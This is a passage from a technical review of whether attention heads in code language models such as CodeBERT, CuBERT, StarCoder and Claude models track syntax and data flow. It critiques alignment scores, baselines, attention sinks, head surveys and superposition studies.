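| 0.05 | data flow | 6 | 2 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the head has perfect precision on syntax but misses two out of three syntax links, and it appears not to track data flow. At 0.05, it finds every link of both kinds, plus one unlinked pair.

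Precision should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. The program has 36 pairs of non-adjacent tokens, three of which are syntax links, so a head that picked pairs at random would have a precision of about 8%. The chance rate is usually lower in longer programs because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of links.

### Scores for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

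Wan and colleagues applied the alignment score to CodeBERT, a 2020 model trained on code and its descriptions in English, and to GraphCodeBERT, which adds data flow to the training. Each has 12 layers of 12 heads and no causal mask. The researchers sampled 5,000 code snippets from the models' training data, set the threshold at 0.3, and left out heads with fewer than 100 weights above it. The best head in CodeBERT, in layer 11, scored 67.25%, and the best in GraphCodeBERT, in layer 12, scored 59%. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers, where the scores were highest.

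Each of these figures is the highest among up to 144 heads, and Wan and colleagues give neither a chance rate nor recall. The relation they chose also has little to do with long-range dependencies, because tokens that share a parent are usually in the same statement, while a variable's definition and its use usually have different parents. Neither data-flow edge in the ten-token program would count as a match. They acknowledge that they studied only the syntax tree and leave data flow to future work.

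A head could also earn a good score through position alone. In `x = 7`, a head that always attends two tokens ahead links the variable to its value whatever either of them is. To detect such heads, Wan and colleagues measure how much a head's weights vary from program to program:

`variability = Σ |α_ij − mean(α_ij)| / (2 · Σ α_ij)`

The mean is the average weight between positions *i* and *j* over all programs. A head that always attends to the next token has the same weights every time, so its variability is 0. If a head puts all its attention on one position in half the programs and on another in the rest, its variability is 0.5. With more possible targets, variability approaches 1. By this measure, the attention of the CodeBERT head with the best alignment score depends on content. Another head, in layer 2, mostly attends to the next token.

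The measure covers only the first ten tokens of each program, on the assumption that positional patterns look the same further on. In a Python function, the first ten tokens often end within the parameter list, where most functions look alike. A head that responds to content could therefore have low variability because the content hardly varies there.

The same researchers also used attention maps to rebuild the syntax tree, assuming that two neighbouring tokens belong together if they distribute their attention in similar ways. They split the program where neighbouring rows of the map differed most, then split each part in the same way until only single tokens remained. Measured against the correct tree, the result had an F-score of 45% for CodeBERT and 51% for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 26% for a tree that always branches to the right and 17% for a random tree. Wan and colleagues report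 the best of several layers, heads and distance measures, which favours the models but is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Attention maps therefore contain information about how tokens group together, even where no single large weight connects two related tokens.

### Fixed distances and keywords as baselines

A baseline shows how well a simple rule would do without a model. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced CodeSyntax, a dataset for such comparisons. It has 18,701 Python functions and 13,711 Java functions, with about 2.2 million links of several dozen kinds, such as from an `if` to its `else` or from a function's name to its arguments. None of the functions occurs in the training data of the study's two main code models, CodeBERT and the larger CuBERT.

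CodeSyntax needs no threshold. For each link, a head is correct if the token it attends to most is the first token of the linked part. The score for each kind of link is the accuracy of the model's best head for that kind, and the model's overall score is the average over all kinds. One baseline always picks the token a fixed number of places ahead, and another always picks the next occurrence of a fixed keyword. The distance or keyword is also chosen to maximize accuracy for each kind of link, so selection raises the scores of both the heads and the baselines.

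The fixed distance beat every model. In Python it scored 43.6%, against 39.2% for CuBERT and 33.1% for CodeBERT. Using the better of the two rules for each kind of link raised the score to 49.4%. The gap was wider in Java, where this combination scored 60.4% and CuBERT scored 39.7%. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as CodeBERT but was trained only on ordinary text, scored 34.5% in Python, slightly more than CodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT scored 39.3%, so training on data flow seems to have helped.

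Attention did much better on natural language than on code. On grammatical links between English words, the best fixed-distance baseline scored 47.1% and the language model BERT scored 64.6%. In German, the baseline scored 36.3% and the best model 67.4%. Shen and colleagues suggest that code is harder because its links are longer. The average distance for any kind of link is at most ten tokens in their English and German data, but it can exceed a hundred in code.

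The results for individual links in Python don't quite support that explanation.

| Link | Best CuBERT head | Best fixed distance | Distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` to its `else` | 92.7% | 5.7% | 17 |
| `if` to its body | 31.5% | 23.1% | 7 |
| body of `if` to body of `else` | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12 |
| `for` to its body | 30.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| variable to assigned value | 39.8% | 71.2% | 2 |
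| `while` condition to body | 16.2% | 48.5% | 4 |
| function name to arguments | 59.3% | 93.2% | 2 |

CuBERT outperforms a fixed rule by the most on the link from `if` to `else`, where the distance varies so much that the rule is nearly useless. It trails the rule by the most on short links, because their distance is nearly always the same. The low average therefore does not mean that heads are worse than a simple rule at following long links, and the first row of the table matters more than the last for a study of long-range dependencies.

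Even there, the head does not seem to follow the syntax tree. In one example, its attention went correctly from `if` to `else` when the code between them was simple, but stopped at a `while` when the body contained a loop. Shen and colleagues examined 50 errors on this link in Python, and 34 involved `if` statements that were nested or close together. This suggests that the head attends to a likely keyword nearby without tracking the nesting.

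The scoring is also strict, because only the first token of a linked part counts, and a part such as a loop body may contain dozens. When Shen and colleagues accepted any token in the part, CuBERT rose to 64.3% in Python, just above the fixed distance at 63.6% but below the combined rules at 66.8%. In 15 of 50 errors on the link from `if` to its body, the head attended to a colon or a line break instead. Wan and colleagues would count attention from `if` to its colon as a match, since the two share a parent, so the same attention weight can be an error in one study and a match in the other.

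Another kind of error is more encouraging for variable tracking. On links between the body of an `if` and the body of its `else`, 38 of the 50 Python errors went to another token with the same name as the starting token. These predictions are wrong for syntax, but a head must first match identical names to look up a variable.

### Low recall at a high threshold

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed criticism of attention maps as evidence. It compares attention maps with both syntax and data flow for 3,000 Python functions, each under 500 tokens and with comments removed. The models ranged from 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters and included CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, several versions of CodeT5, and CodeGen, the largest.

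They first object to the threshold of 0.3, which earlier studies had adopted without testing alternatives. This threshold discards more than 99.5% of all attention weights. In CodeBERT, for example, 59% of the weights are practically zero, 39% are positive but at most 0.05, 1.5% are between 0.05 and 0.3, and only 0.14% are above 0.3.

This figure is less bad than it sounds. The weights in a row add up to 1, so a token can put a weight above 0.3 on at most three others. In a program of 300 tokens, that means at most 1% of the weights can pass the threshold. Anand and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.05, which still discards about 98% of the weights in CodeBERT. The share of weights that a threshold removes is therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold is a good one.

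Low recall is a better argument against a threshold of 0.3. At that threshold, Anand and colleagues found the same high precision as earlier work but very low recall, so the attention weights above it cover only a small part of the syntax tree. Of the thresholds they tested, 0.05 gave the highest F-score for most heads. The head with the highest F-score in each layer recovered about 30% to 40% of syntax links and around 50% of data-flow edges.

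With the new method, recall fell in the deeper layers of models without a decoder, such as CodeBERT, whereas Wan and colleagues had found the highest alignment in those layers. Both results can be true because a deep head may give large weights to a few correct pairs but miss most of the others.

Anand and colleagues also report that attention links keywords and symbols with one another, and identifiers with one another, but not keywords with identifiers. In one of their examples, a head attends from `if` to the related `is` but not to `ignore`, the variable in the condition. They measured how far a head's map was from the correct graph with graph edit distance, the number of links to add or delete to turn one into the other. The distance to the full syntax graph was 1.5 to 2 times the distance to a graph with only the links among keywords and symbols.

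That comparison supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Suppose the full graph has 100 links that the smaller graph lacks. Each of these links that appears in the head's map lowers the distance by one, since it no longer has to be deleted, and each one missing from the map raises the distance by one. The distance therefore rises if more than half of them are missing. If the map contained 40 of the 100, the distance would still rise by 20. The rise shows that the head's map lacks most of these links, but not that the model fails to encode them.

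Averaging over the pieces of a word may add to the gap, since tokenizers split identifiers more often than keywords. If a head gives a total attention of 0.12 to an identifier in three pieces, the average of 0.04 falls below the threshold, while an unsplit keyword with the same total would pass. Averaging can't be the full explanation, because it also affects links between two identifiers, and half of the data-flow edges still passed the threshold.

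Anand and colleagues argue from these results that the models cannot work out which path a program will take, and that this may be a fundamental limitation of transformers. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, because information in a condition can reach a token through several layers and intermediate tokens, without any direct attention weight between `if` and the variable. The second claim now looks weak, since nearly all the models that write software today are transformers.

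### Next-token attention

According to Anand and colleagues, the heads with the best precision often only attend to the next token. A token in code nearly always has a syntactic link to the one after it, so such a head scores well without tracking anything. They illustrate this with a CodeBERT head from layer 9 and cite the high precision that Wan and colleagues reported as an example of misleading results.

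The ten-token program shows how serious this problem could be. It has nine pairs of neighbours, six of which share a parent. If the comparison includes neighbours, a head that always attends to the next token has a precision and recall of two thirds.

But Wan and colleagues say in a footnote that they exclude adjacent tokens. If *f* is 0 for all neighbours, as the footnote seems to mean, the same head scores zero. If neighbours are left out of both sums instead, the head has no pairs left, and a real head of this type would probably have fewer than the required 100 large weights. Next-token attention could not produce a score of 67.25% under either reading. The variability of the best head is also evidence against a purely positional pattern. So this part of the criticism does not apply to their main result unless their code departed from the footnote.

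The footnote doesn't resolve the broader worry about position, because a head that attends two tokens ahead passes its test. CodeSyntax shows that this rule finds the value of an assignment 71% of the time and the arguments of a function 93% of the time. Wan and colleagues could have settled the matter by scoring fixed distances the same way they scored heads. The footnote also doesn't change the low recall.

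### Relations divided among heads

Different heads may find different links, so a recall of 40% for the best head does not mean that the model has missed the other 60%. Suppose one head links the brackets in the ten-token program and another links `if` to its colon. Each has a recall of one third, but together they find two thirds of the syntax links. With 12 heads in a layer, the combined recall could be anywhere between the best head's recall and 100%. Anand and colleagues report the best head's recall but describe it as the share of relations that the models encode, which their method cannot establish.

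The same choice may distort comparisons between models. Anand and colleagues found that larger models captured fewer relations, and that the 3.7-billion-parameter CodeGen captured almost none in its deeper layers. But CodeGen has a causal mask, which rules out half of all pairs, and it probably has attention sinks. Either could lower a single head's scores even if the model as a whole keeps no less information.

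*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a general language model, on passages from novels. Excluding attention sinks, the median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention. If heads behave similarly on code, scoring each one against a single relation will miss most of what it does.

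One remedy is to combine the heads first. Zhang, Li and Jin (2022), in *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, took the largest weight that any head in a layer gave to each pair of tokens. They built a maximum spanning tree from these weights, which is the set of links with the largest total weight that connects all tokens without forming a loop. They then labelled each link with the head it came from. They used the last layer of a CodeBERT model they had fine-tuned to summarise Python functions.

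In 1,000 functions, this produced 1,826 links between occurrences of `self`, the name Python methods use for the object they belong to. Most came from heads 1, 6 and 10. Another 122 links connected `def`, which opens a function, with `return`, mainly through heads 10 and 12. Different heads therefore favour different relations, although head 10 contributes to both. Before the further training, CodeBERT produced only 9 links between `def` and `return`, so these patterns depend on the task as well as the model.

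Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the links were useful for handling variable misuse, in which a program uses the wrong variable. Allamanis and colleagues found this kind of mistake in RavenDB. In the test, a separate model called GREAT has to find the mistake and pick the right variable, using a graph of the program.

| Graph given to GREAT | Mistakes found and repaired |
|---|---|
| Links between neighbouring tokens only | 72.1% |
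| Neighbours and links from CodeBERT's attention | 77.3% |
| Neighbours and links from GraphCodeBERT's attention | 77.8% |
| Hand-designed graph with 22 kinds of link | 78.2% |

The links from attention gave GREAT 86% to 94% of the benefit of the hand-designed graph. This is stronger evidence than an alignment score, because random or trivial links would be unlikely to help so much. But Zhang and colleagues did not test a graph that only connects identical names, which might produce much of the same gain. The experiment also shows only that another model can use the information in these maps, and CodeBERT itself may not use it the same way.

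Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, extended the search to much larger models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama. For a given piece of code, they divide all other tokens into those that have a particular relation to it and those that don't. They call a head a semantic attention head if it gives more total attention to the related tokens and the difference is statistically significant across many examples. The relations include data dependence, which corresponds to data flow, and control dependence, which holds when a condition decides whether a statement runs. The table gives the number of semantic heads on a set of Java programs and then on a set of C and C++ programs.

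| Model | Total heads | Data dependence | Control dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 144 | 133 / 115 | 65 / 93 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 144 | 135 / 124 | 71 / 86 |
| UnixCoder | 144 | 23 / 58 | 50 / 44 |
| StarCoder | 1,920 | 1,253 / 1,892 | 0 / 0 |
| CodeLlama | 960 | 100 / 977 | 0 / 0 |

These counts are too high to identify specialised heads, since 133 of CodeBERT's 144 heads are labelled semantic. Ma and colleagues used more than 10,000 examples for the smaller models, enough to make even a slight preference for related tokens statistically significant. They also did not control for distance. Related statements are often close together, so a head that attends to nearby code could pass the test.

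The figures for the larger models are even less reliable because they are based on only 100 randomly chosen examples. One of the CodeLlama counts is higher than the total number of heads Ma and colleagues report for the model, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

In StarCoder, 98.2% of the heads that qualified for data dependence in Java also qualified in C and C++. Ma and colleagues take such overlap between languages as a sign that models share patterns across them. But 1,892 of StarCoder's 1,920 heads qualified in C and C++, so a random selection of heads would have an expected overlap of 98.5%.

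The decoder of CodeT5+, which also has a causal mask, had no heads that passed the test for control dependence either, while its encoder had 199 and 252 out of 384. Ma and colleagues suggest that decoders concentrate on what they need for the next token. However, a head can give the relevant condition more attention than any other token and still fail the test, because it fails whenever the unrelated tokens receive more attention in total.

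### Weighting attention by what it moves

As attention sinks show, a head can give a token a large weight and still copy little from it if the token's value vector is small. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, therefore brought a measure from research on natural language to code. The output of an attention layer at token *i* is a sum over all heads and all tokens *j*:

`output_i = Σ_heads Σ_j α_ij · f(x_j)`

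Here x_j is the vector of token *j* before the attention layer, and f(x_j) is that vector after the head's value and output matrices transform it. Each head has its own α and *f*. The norm, or length, of α_ij · f(x_j) measures how much token *j* contributes to token *i* through that head.

In the ten-token program, suppose 0.6 of the attention from `)` goes to the start token and 0.2 goes to `(`. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, their contributions have lengths of 0.06 and 0.4. The opening bracket then supplies most of what the head moves to `)`, even though its low weight in the attention map suggests that it matters little.

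Saad and Sharma found that the special tokens at the start and end of CodeBERT's input received more attention on average than any type of code token, but contributed less than identifiers and symbols.

Norms also matched the syntax tree better than attention weights alone in most layers. Saad and Sharma compared the best head in each layer with and without norms, using Wan and colleagues' alignment score on Python code. With norms, the score rose from 54.8% to 83.4% in layer 2, from 38.8% to 76.7% in layer 4, and from 37.4% to 48.1% in layer 12. It fell slightly in a few layers, such as layer 3, where it dropped from 34% to 27.9%. The best alignment is near the beginning of the model with norms, but near the end with attention weights alone.

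The comparison has a weakness, however. Attention weights in each row add up to 1, but norms can take any size, so Saad and Sharma rescaled the norms to between 0 and 1 before comparing them with the alignment score. The same threshold of 0.3 may therefore keep many more pairs for one measure than for the other. They report only precision, which can rise while recall falls if the threshold keeps only the few largest contributions. They also don't say whether they left out neighbouring tokens. If they did not, next-token attention could account for part of the high scores in the early layers.

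A norm measures how much a head adds to the residual stream, but not what effect the addition has. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) found two heads, in layers 27 and 30 of a code model, that both help predict closing brackets. Their attention patterns were similar, but their functions differed. To find out whether a head's attention affects the model's answer, researchers need to remove or change that attention.

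### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these comparisons on the code models of 2025 or 2026, but the existing results still influence what people write about current systems. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that write queries for analysing code, relies on Anand and colleagues to argue that models of every size have trouble linking identifiers to syntax. But the largest model Anand and colleagues compared had 3.7 billion parameters, and the newest dated from 2023.

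The older experiments also provide little evidence about very long distances. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT accept at most 512 tokens, so studies of those models used short functions or truncated longer ones. An alignment score from a 400-token function doesn't show whether a head would still attend to the definition among tens of thousands of tokens, where its attention is divided among many more of them.

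*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) examined attention in Pythia-1.4B at three stages of training, using chains of assignments such as `a = 42; b = a;` and similar chains in English. In English, heads attended from each link to the one before it at every stage. In code, the same pattern appeared later in training and remained weaker, which the paper attributes partly to the small amount of code in the training data. This test is closer to variable tracking than most of the earlier comparisons, but it covers only one small model that was not built for programming.

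*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a more demanding score. It generates short programs that predict where a head will attend, then divides the overlap between the predicted and actual attention by their union. Both missing and extra links therefore lower a head's score. For the ten-token program and a threshold of 0.05, the syntax score would be 3 divided by 6, or 50%. The best program for each head clearly beat the random and uniform attention baselines in every model.

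*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* reports that larger models were easier to describe in this way, and suggests that with more heads available, each can take on a narrower job. If so, the low scores that Anand and colleagues found for the best head in large models could partly reflect work being split among more heads. Testing this on code would require combining the heads of a layer and reporting both precision and recall.

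*CodeTD* (2026) uses attention maps to detect errors in generated code without comparing the maps with a syntax tree. It treats the map as a network of weighted links between the user's request and the generated code. In its example, correct code has strong links to the request, while code with invented content has weak ones.

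## What surveys of attention heads find

In a survey of attention heads, researchers record where every head in a model attends, group the heads that behave alike, and then look for a description of each group. Surveys can turn up unexpected patterns, whereas a comparison with a syntax tree can find only the relations that a researcher has listed in advance. Surveys can also show how common each pattern is and which heads are worth testing in experiments.

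Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did an early survey of attention heads in BERT. According to *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, they found that some heads consistently followed a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its direct object, while others had no clear focus. They also noticed heads that seemed to do nothing, which Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* as an early observation of attention sinks.

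### Recurring types of head

Four patterns come up again and again. The examples in the table refer to this program:

```python
x = 7
name = "Ada"
print(name)
print(x + 1)
```

| Type | Where the head attends | Example | Look of the attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The token just before the current one | From `7` to the `=` before it | A line next to the diagonal |
| Duplicate-token head | An earlier copy of the current token | From the last `x` to the first `x` | Scattered points |
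| Induction head | The token after an earlier copy | From the second `print` to the first `(` | Diagonal stripes where text repeats |
| Head with an attention sink | The first token, whatever the current one is | From `+` to the start of the file | A vertical stripe at the left edge |

None of these types retrieves the value of `x` on its own. A duplicate-token head attends to the right name but not to the `7` beside it. Shen and colleagues saw CuBERT heads that similarly attend to matching names. The head that performs the first step of a variable lookup is similar to a previous-token head, but it attends two tokens back instead of one.

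Researchers have described many other types of attention head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as Tuesday after Monday. In code, a head like this could help the model write `case 2` after `case 1`. The paper also mentions copy suppression heads, which attend to an earlier word and make the model less likely to repeat it.

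### Why attention sinks arise

A head that looks up variables has one to look up at the final `x` but not at the `+` after it. Its attention weights at `+` must still add up to 1, and spreading them evenly would add an average of the whole file to the vector there. If the head instead puts most of its weight on a sink with a small value vector, it adds little, which in effect switches it off.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models can't solve some tasks without an attention sink. In one such task, a model has to output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The head cannot shrink the value vectors of ordinary tokens to zero, because it needs them at the trigger, so at other positions it has to put its attention where it won't affect the output. Any single-layer model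 with almost no error must put almost all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. With more layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. A model can solve the task with no attention on the start token if it replaces the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1.

The first token suits this role because, under a causal mask, it is the only one that every position can attend to. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it scores well regardless of the query. In GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink to three interacting parts of the model, including a constant added to every query. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink, on code as well as on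 prose. Models that lack these parts also have sinks, so sinks must form in more than one way.

Sinks may also keep token vectors from mixing too much in long texts. Each attention layer blends the vectors of different tokens, and after many layers they can become hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread through the model Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and their measurements agreed. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of the heads formed strong sinks.

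A head can attend mostly to a sink token on one kind of text and still be active on another. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Guo and colleagues of a head in Llama 2 7B that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles but shows varied patterns on GitHub code. A survey that used only prose would list this head as inactive.

### Sorting the attention maps of a code model

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) surveyed attention heads in StarCoder2, a family of code models, on Java programs in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. The three models have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads, too many to inspect by eye on thousands of programs, so the researchers treated each attention map as a picture and trained an image model, AP-MAE, on 72 million of them.

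AP-MAE learns by reconstructing attention maps of 256 by 256 tokens that have half their squares blanked out. To do this well, it has to learn which layouts are common. It also summarises each map as a list of 512 numbers, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to group similar maps. Katzy and colleagues took the logarithm of the attention weights before training. Without this step, the few tokens with very large weights dominated the training and the reconstructions were corrupted.

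The researchers collected maps from 11 tasks, such as predicting a missing identifier, an operator, a closing bracket or the end of a line, and clustered each head's maps separately. Some clusters had bands parallel to the diagonal, and others had vertical lines. A third kind contained squares of different sizes, which the researchers had not seen described before. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, so they probably depend on the structure of the code. A block whose tokens attend mostly to one another would produce such a square, but nobody has tested this explanation yet.

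Katzy and colleagues compare the diagonal bands to those of induction heads. The resemblance is only visual, because a head that favours the last few tokens also produces a band near the diagonal. Testing the heads on repeated random sequences, which Olsson and colleagues used to identify induction heads, would distinguish the two kinds of head.

The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the model was about to make a mistake, using the cluster that each head's map fell into. Half the examples were correct predictions, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier reached just over 70% for line endings in the largest model, but only 55% to 60% for identifiers. Predicting an identifier is the closest of these tasks to variable tracking, so the overall shape of the maps is a weak indicator of whether the model has found the right variable.

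### What happens when AP-MAE's chosen heads are removed

Katzy and colleagues then used the classifier to choose which heads to remove. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect", and zeroed the output of those at either extreme. They tested each removal on 1,000 predictions that StarCoder2 had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

Removing a few heads increased the number of correct predictions. The largest gain was 271 predictions out of 2,000 (13.6%), for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. This matches the paper's headline figure, which is therefore a best case, not an average. For string literals, the largest gain in any model was 112 predictions (5.6%).

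The even split between right and wrong predictions also makes the result look better than it would in normal use. If removing the heads corrects 300 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and spoils 29 of the 1,000 right ones, the net gain is 271. But if the model is normally right 90% of the time, the same rates would correct 30 predictions in every thousand and spoil 26, a net gain of only 4. The method would be useful in practice only if there were a way to predict when removing the heads would help.

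Removing too many heads made the model get every prediction wrong. In the smallest model, this happened on string literals after the researchers removed the 200 heads at the "correct" extreme or the 100 at the other. For line endings, the thresholds were 400 and 200 heads, respectively. Accuracy declined only gradually when heads were removed at random, so the number of missing heads doesn't fully explain the collapse.

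Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete to produce the answer. Removing a few heads could let a better circuit determine it, while removing many would destroy the last working one. They did not trace these circuits. They present AP-MAE as a way to decide which heads to study in detail that takes little computation. All their maps covered 256 tokens, so the survey can't show what heads do when a definition is further away than that.

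### Writing a program for each head

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* describes heads with Python code instead of pictures. For each head, the researchers gave a language model a list of the strongest attention weights on some sample sentences. The language model wrote a function to predict the head's whole attention map for a new sentence, then revised it once after receiving examples of the function's best and worst predictions. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150. The researchers then matched each head with the program that fitted it best from the whole collection.

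The paper's main text and appendix give different averages for the match score (overlap divided by union).

| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 79% | not given | not given |

For 99.9% of the heads in TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head. This suggests that a few general programs fit many heads. The paper also reports that programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial share of the heads in GPT-2.

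Attention sinks make a high score easier to get. Suppose that, at the final `x` of the four-line program, a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token of the text and 0.2 to the `7`. A program that predicts a weight of 1 on the first token has an overlap of 0.8 and a union of 1.2, so it scores 67% even though it misses the weight on the `7`, the only one that matters for variable tracking. This may explain why short programs match most of the attention in GPT-2, while a 2024 study cited by He and colleagues failed to interpret more than 90% of the same model's heads.

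A stronger test is to run the language model with the programs in place of the heads' own attention weights. The heads keep their value and output matrices, so a program determines only where a head attends. The researchers replaced the best-matched heads first and measured perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity was as low as 16%, equivalent to a rise from 10 to 11.6.

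Two controls help interpret this figure. In the first, replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, so it matters where these heads attend. In the second, setting the same heads to zero did less damage than the wrong programs but more than the right ones in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, however, zeroing the heads worked about as well as replacing them with the right programs until roughly a quarter were gone. The paper concludes that the heads replaced first are largely attention sinks that the model hardly needs. Replacing heads therefore does little damage partly because of which heads are chosen, rather than how good the programs are.

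The researchers wrote and scored the programs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and did not test them on code. The scores may therefore not reflect how a head behaves on code. For example, a program that always attends to the first token might almost perfectly describe, on stories, a head like the Llama 2 head that becomes active on GitHub files.

### Heads with several functions

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for checking what a head does across the full range of text a model processes. The tool shows where the head attends in many passages and which features account for each attention score. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as "this token is a first name".

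Earlier work had found that one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two more behaviours. In years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into `1` and `776`, the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same in long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", for example. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, which is good evidence that the head performs three unrelated jobs.

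A label for what an attention head does can be correct but too broad. When Luger and colleagues tested one head on each year from 1000 to 1999, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although its attention patterns had suggested that it joins the pieces of any year in that range.

The opposite mistake is to label a head too narrowly. Another head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It seems to copy any content the model has marked as relevant, such as an answer, a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general function, but they are not certain.

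One instructive example for variable tracking is a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The head was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had copied to the position of "a", so the words alone could not explain the attention weight. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

The same is true of the two-head variable lookup, where the later head finds the `7` by the variable name stored at that position. A catalogue based on tokens might label this a head that attends to numbers, which would fit this program but not `x = "Ada"`, where the same head should attend to a string.

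Research on code has also found heads with several roles. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes a small model that predicts a function's argument names in its docstring. One of the heads involved does different things in different parts of the prompt, so a label based on only one part would be incomplete.

For these reasons, a label from typical examples is best treated as a prediction about new inputs. Luger and colleagues tested one such label, for a head that seemed to attend from a country to places outside it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities in a country and one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many ordinary passages did not clearly fit the pattern, so the rule probably covers only part of what the head does. Such tests show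 when a head attends to something, but ablation is needed to show whether the model depends on the head.

Luger and colleagues add that less research has examined heads that often attend over long distances. The main exception is work on retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in a long text.

### Functions spread over several heads

A single function may also be split among several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. For example, two heads might both attend from a variable to its definition and to the nearest bracket. The first head adds 1 to an entry of the residual stream for the definition and another 1 for the bracket. The second adds 1 to the same entry for the definition but subtracts 1 for the bracket. Together they add 2 for the definition and nothing for the bracket, so later layers receive a signal only about the definition, even though each head's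 attention map shows both relations.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs of attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer, built from 100,000 features, in which each feature could move between tokens through any mixture of the original heads. They then trained a second version that tied each feature to a single head. The second version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the first's accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

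A different substitute, trained by He and colleagues, splits each attention layer into thousands of small units, each with one narrow job. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, some of the units were specific to code, including one for `public static` in Java and one for `define` and `include` in PHP. About a quarter of the learned units drew on more than one of the original heads.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offer a way to study such cases without giving each head a fixed label. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, an attention score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature:

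`score = Σ_i Σ_j (query from feature i) · (key from feature j)`

The full sum also includes terms for constants and for anything the features don't capture. The largest terms show why the head attended where it did. The method then calculates how much each head contributed to passing a given feature from one token to another.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate induction with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Several heads carried the name forward, and much of their attention came from a feature in the keys that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of the most relevant heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads, the model predicted other typical names for aunts. When they also held the attention of all remaining heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads had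 the same effect. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

This shows that one function can involve many heads, but those heads may be redundant rather than in superposition. Redundant heads can each do the job alone and be understood separately, whereas heads in superposition make sense only together. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of superposition in a real language model. The results from the substitute layers are indirect, because a substitute may combine heads in ways that the original model does not. If superposition is common, though, a catalogue with one entry per head will miss some functions, however careful the entries are.

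### Do the same heads appear in every training run?

Two models with the same design and training data still start from different random weights. If they develop different heads, a catalogue made for one may not apply to the other. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, using 26 designs that ranged from two layers to the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. They trained most designs 50 times and GPT-2 small five times.

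A head's stability is the average similarity between its attention maps and those of its best match in each of the other runs. The best match is the head in the same layer with the most similar maps. Similarity is the cosine between two maps, which is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they put weight on none of the same positions.

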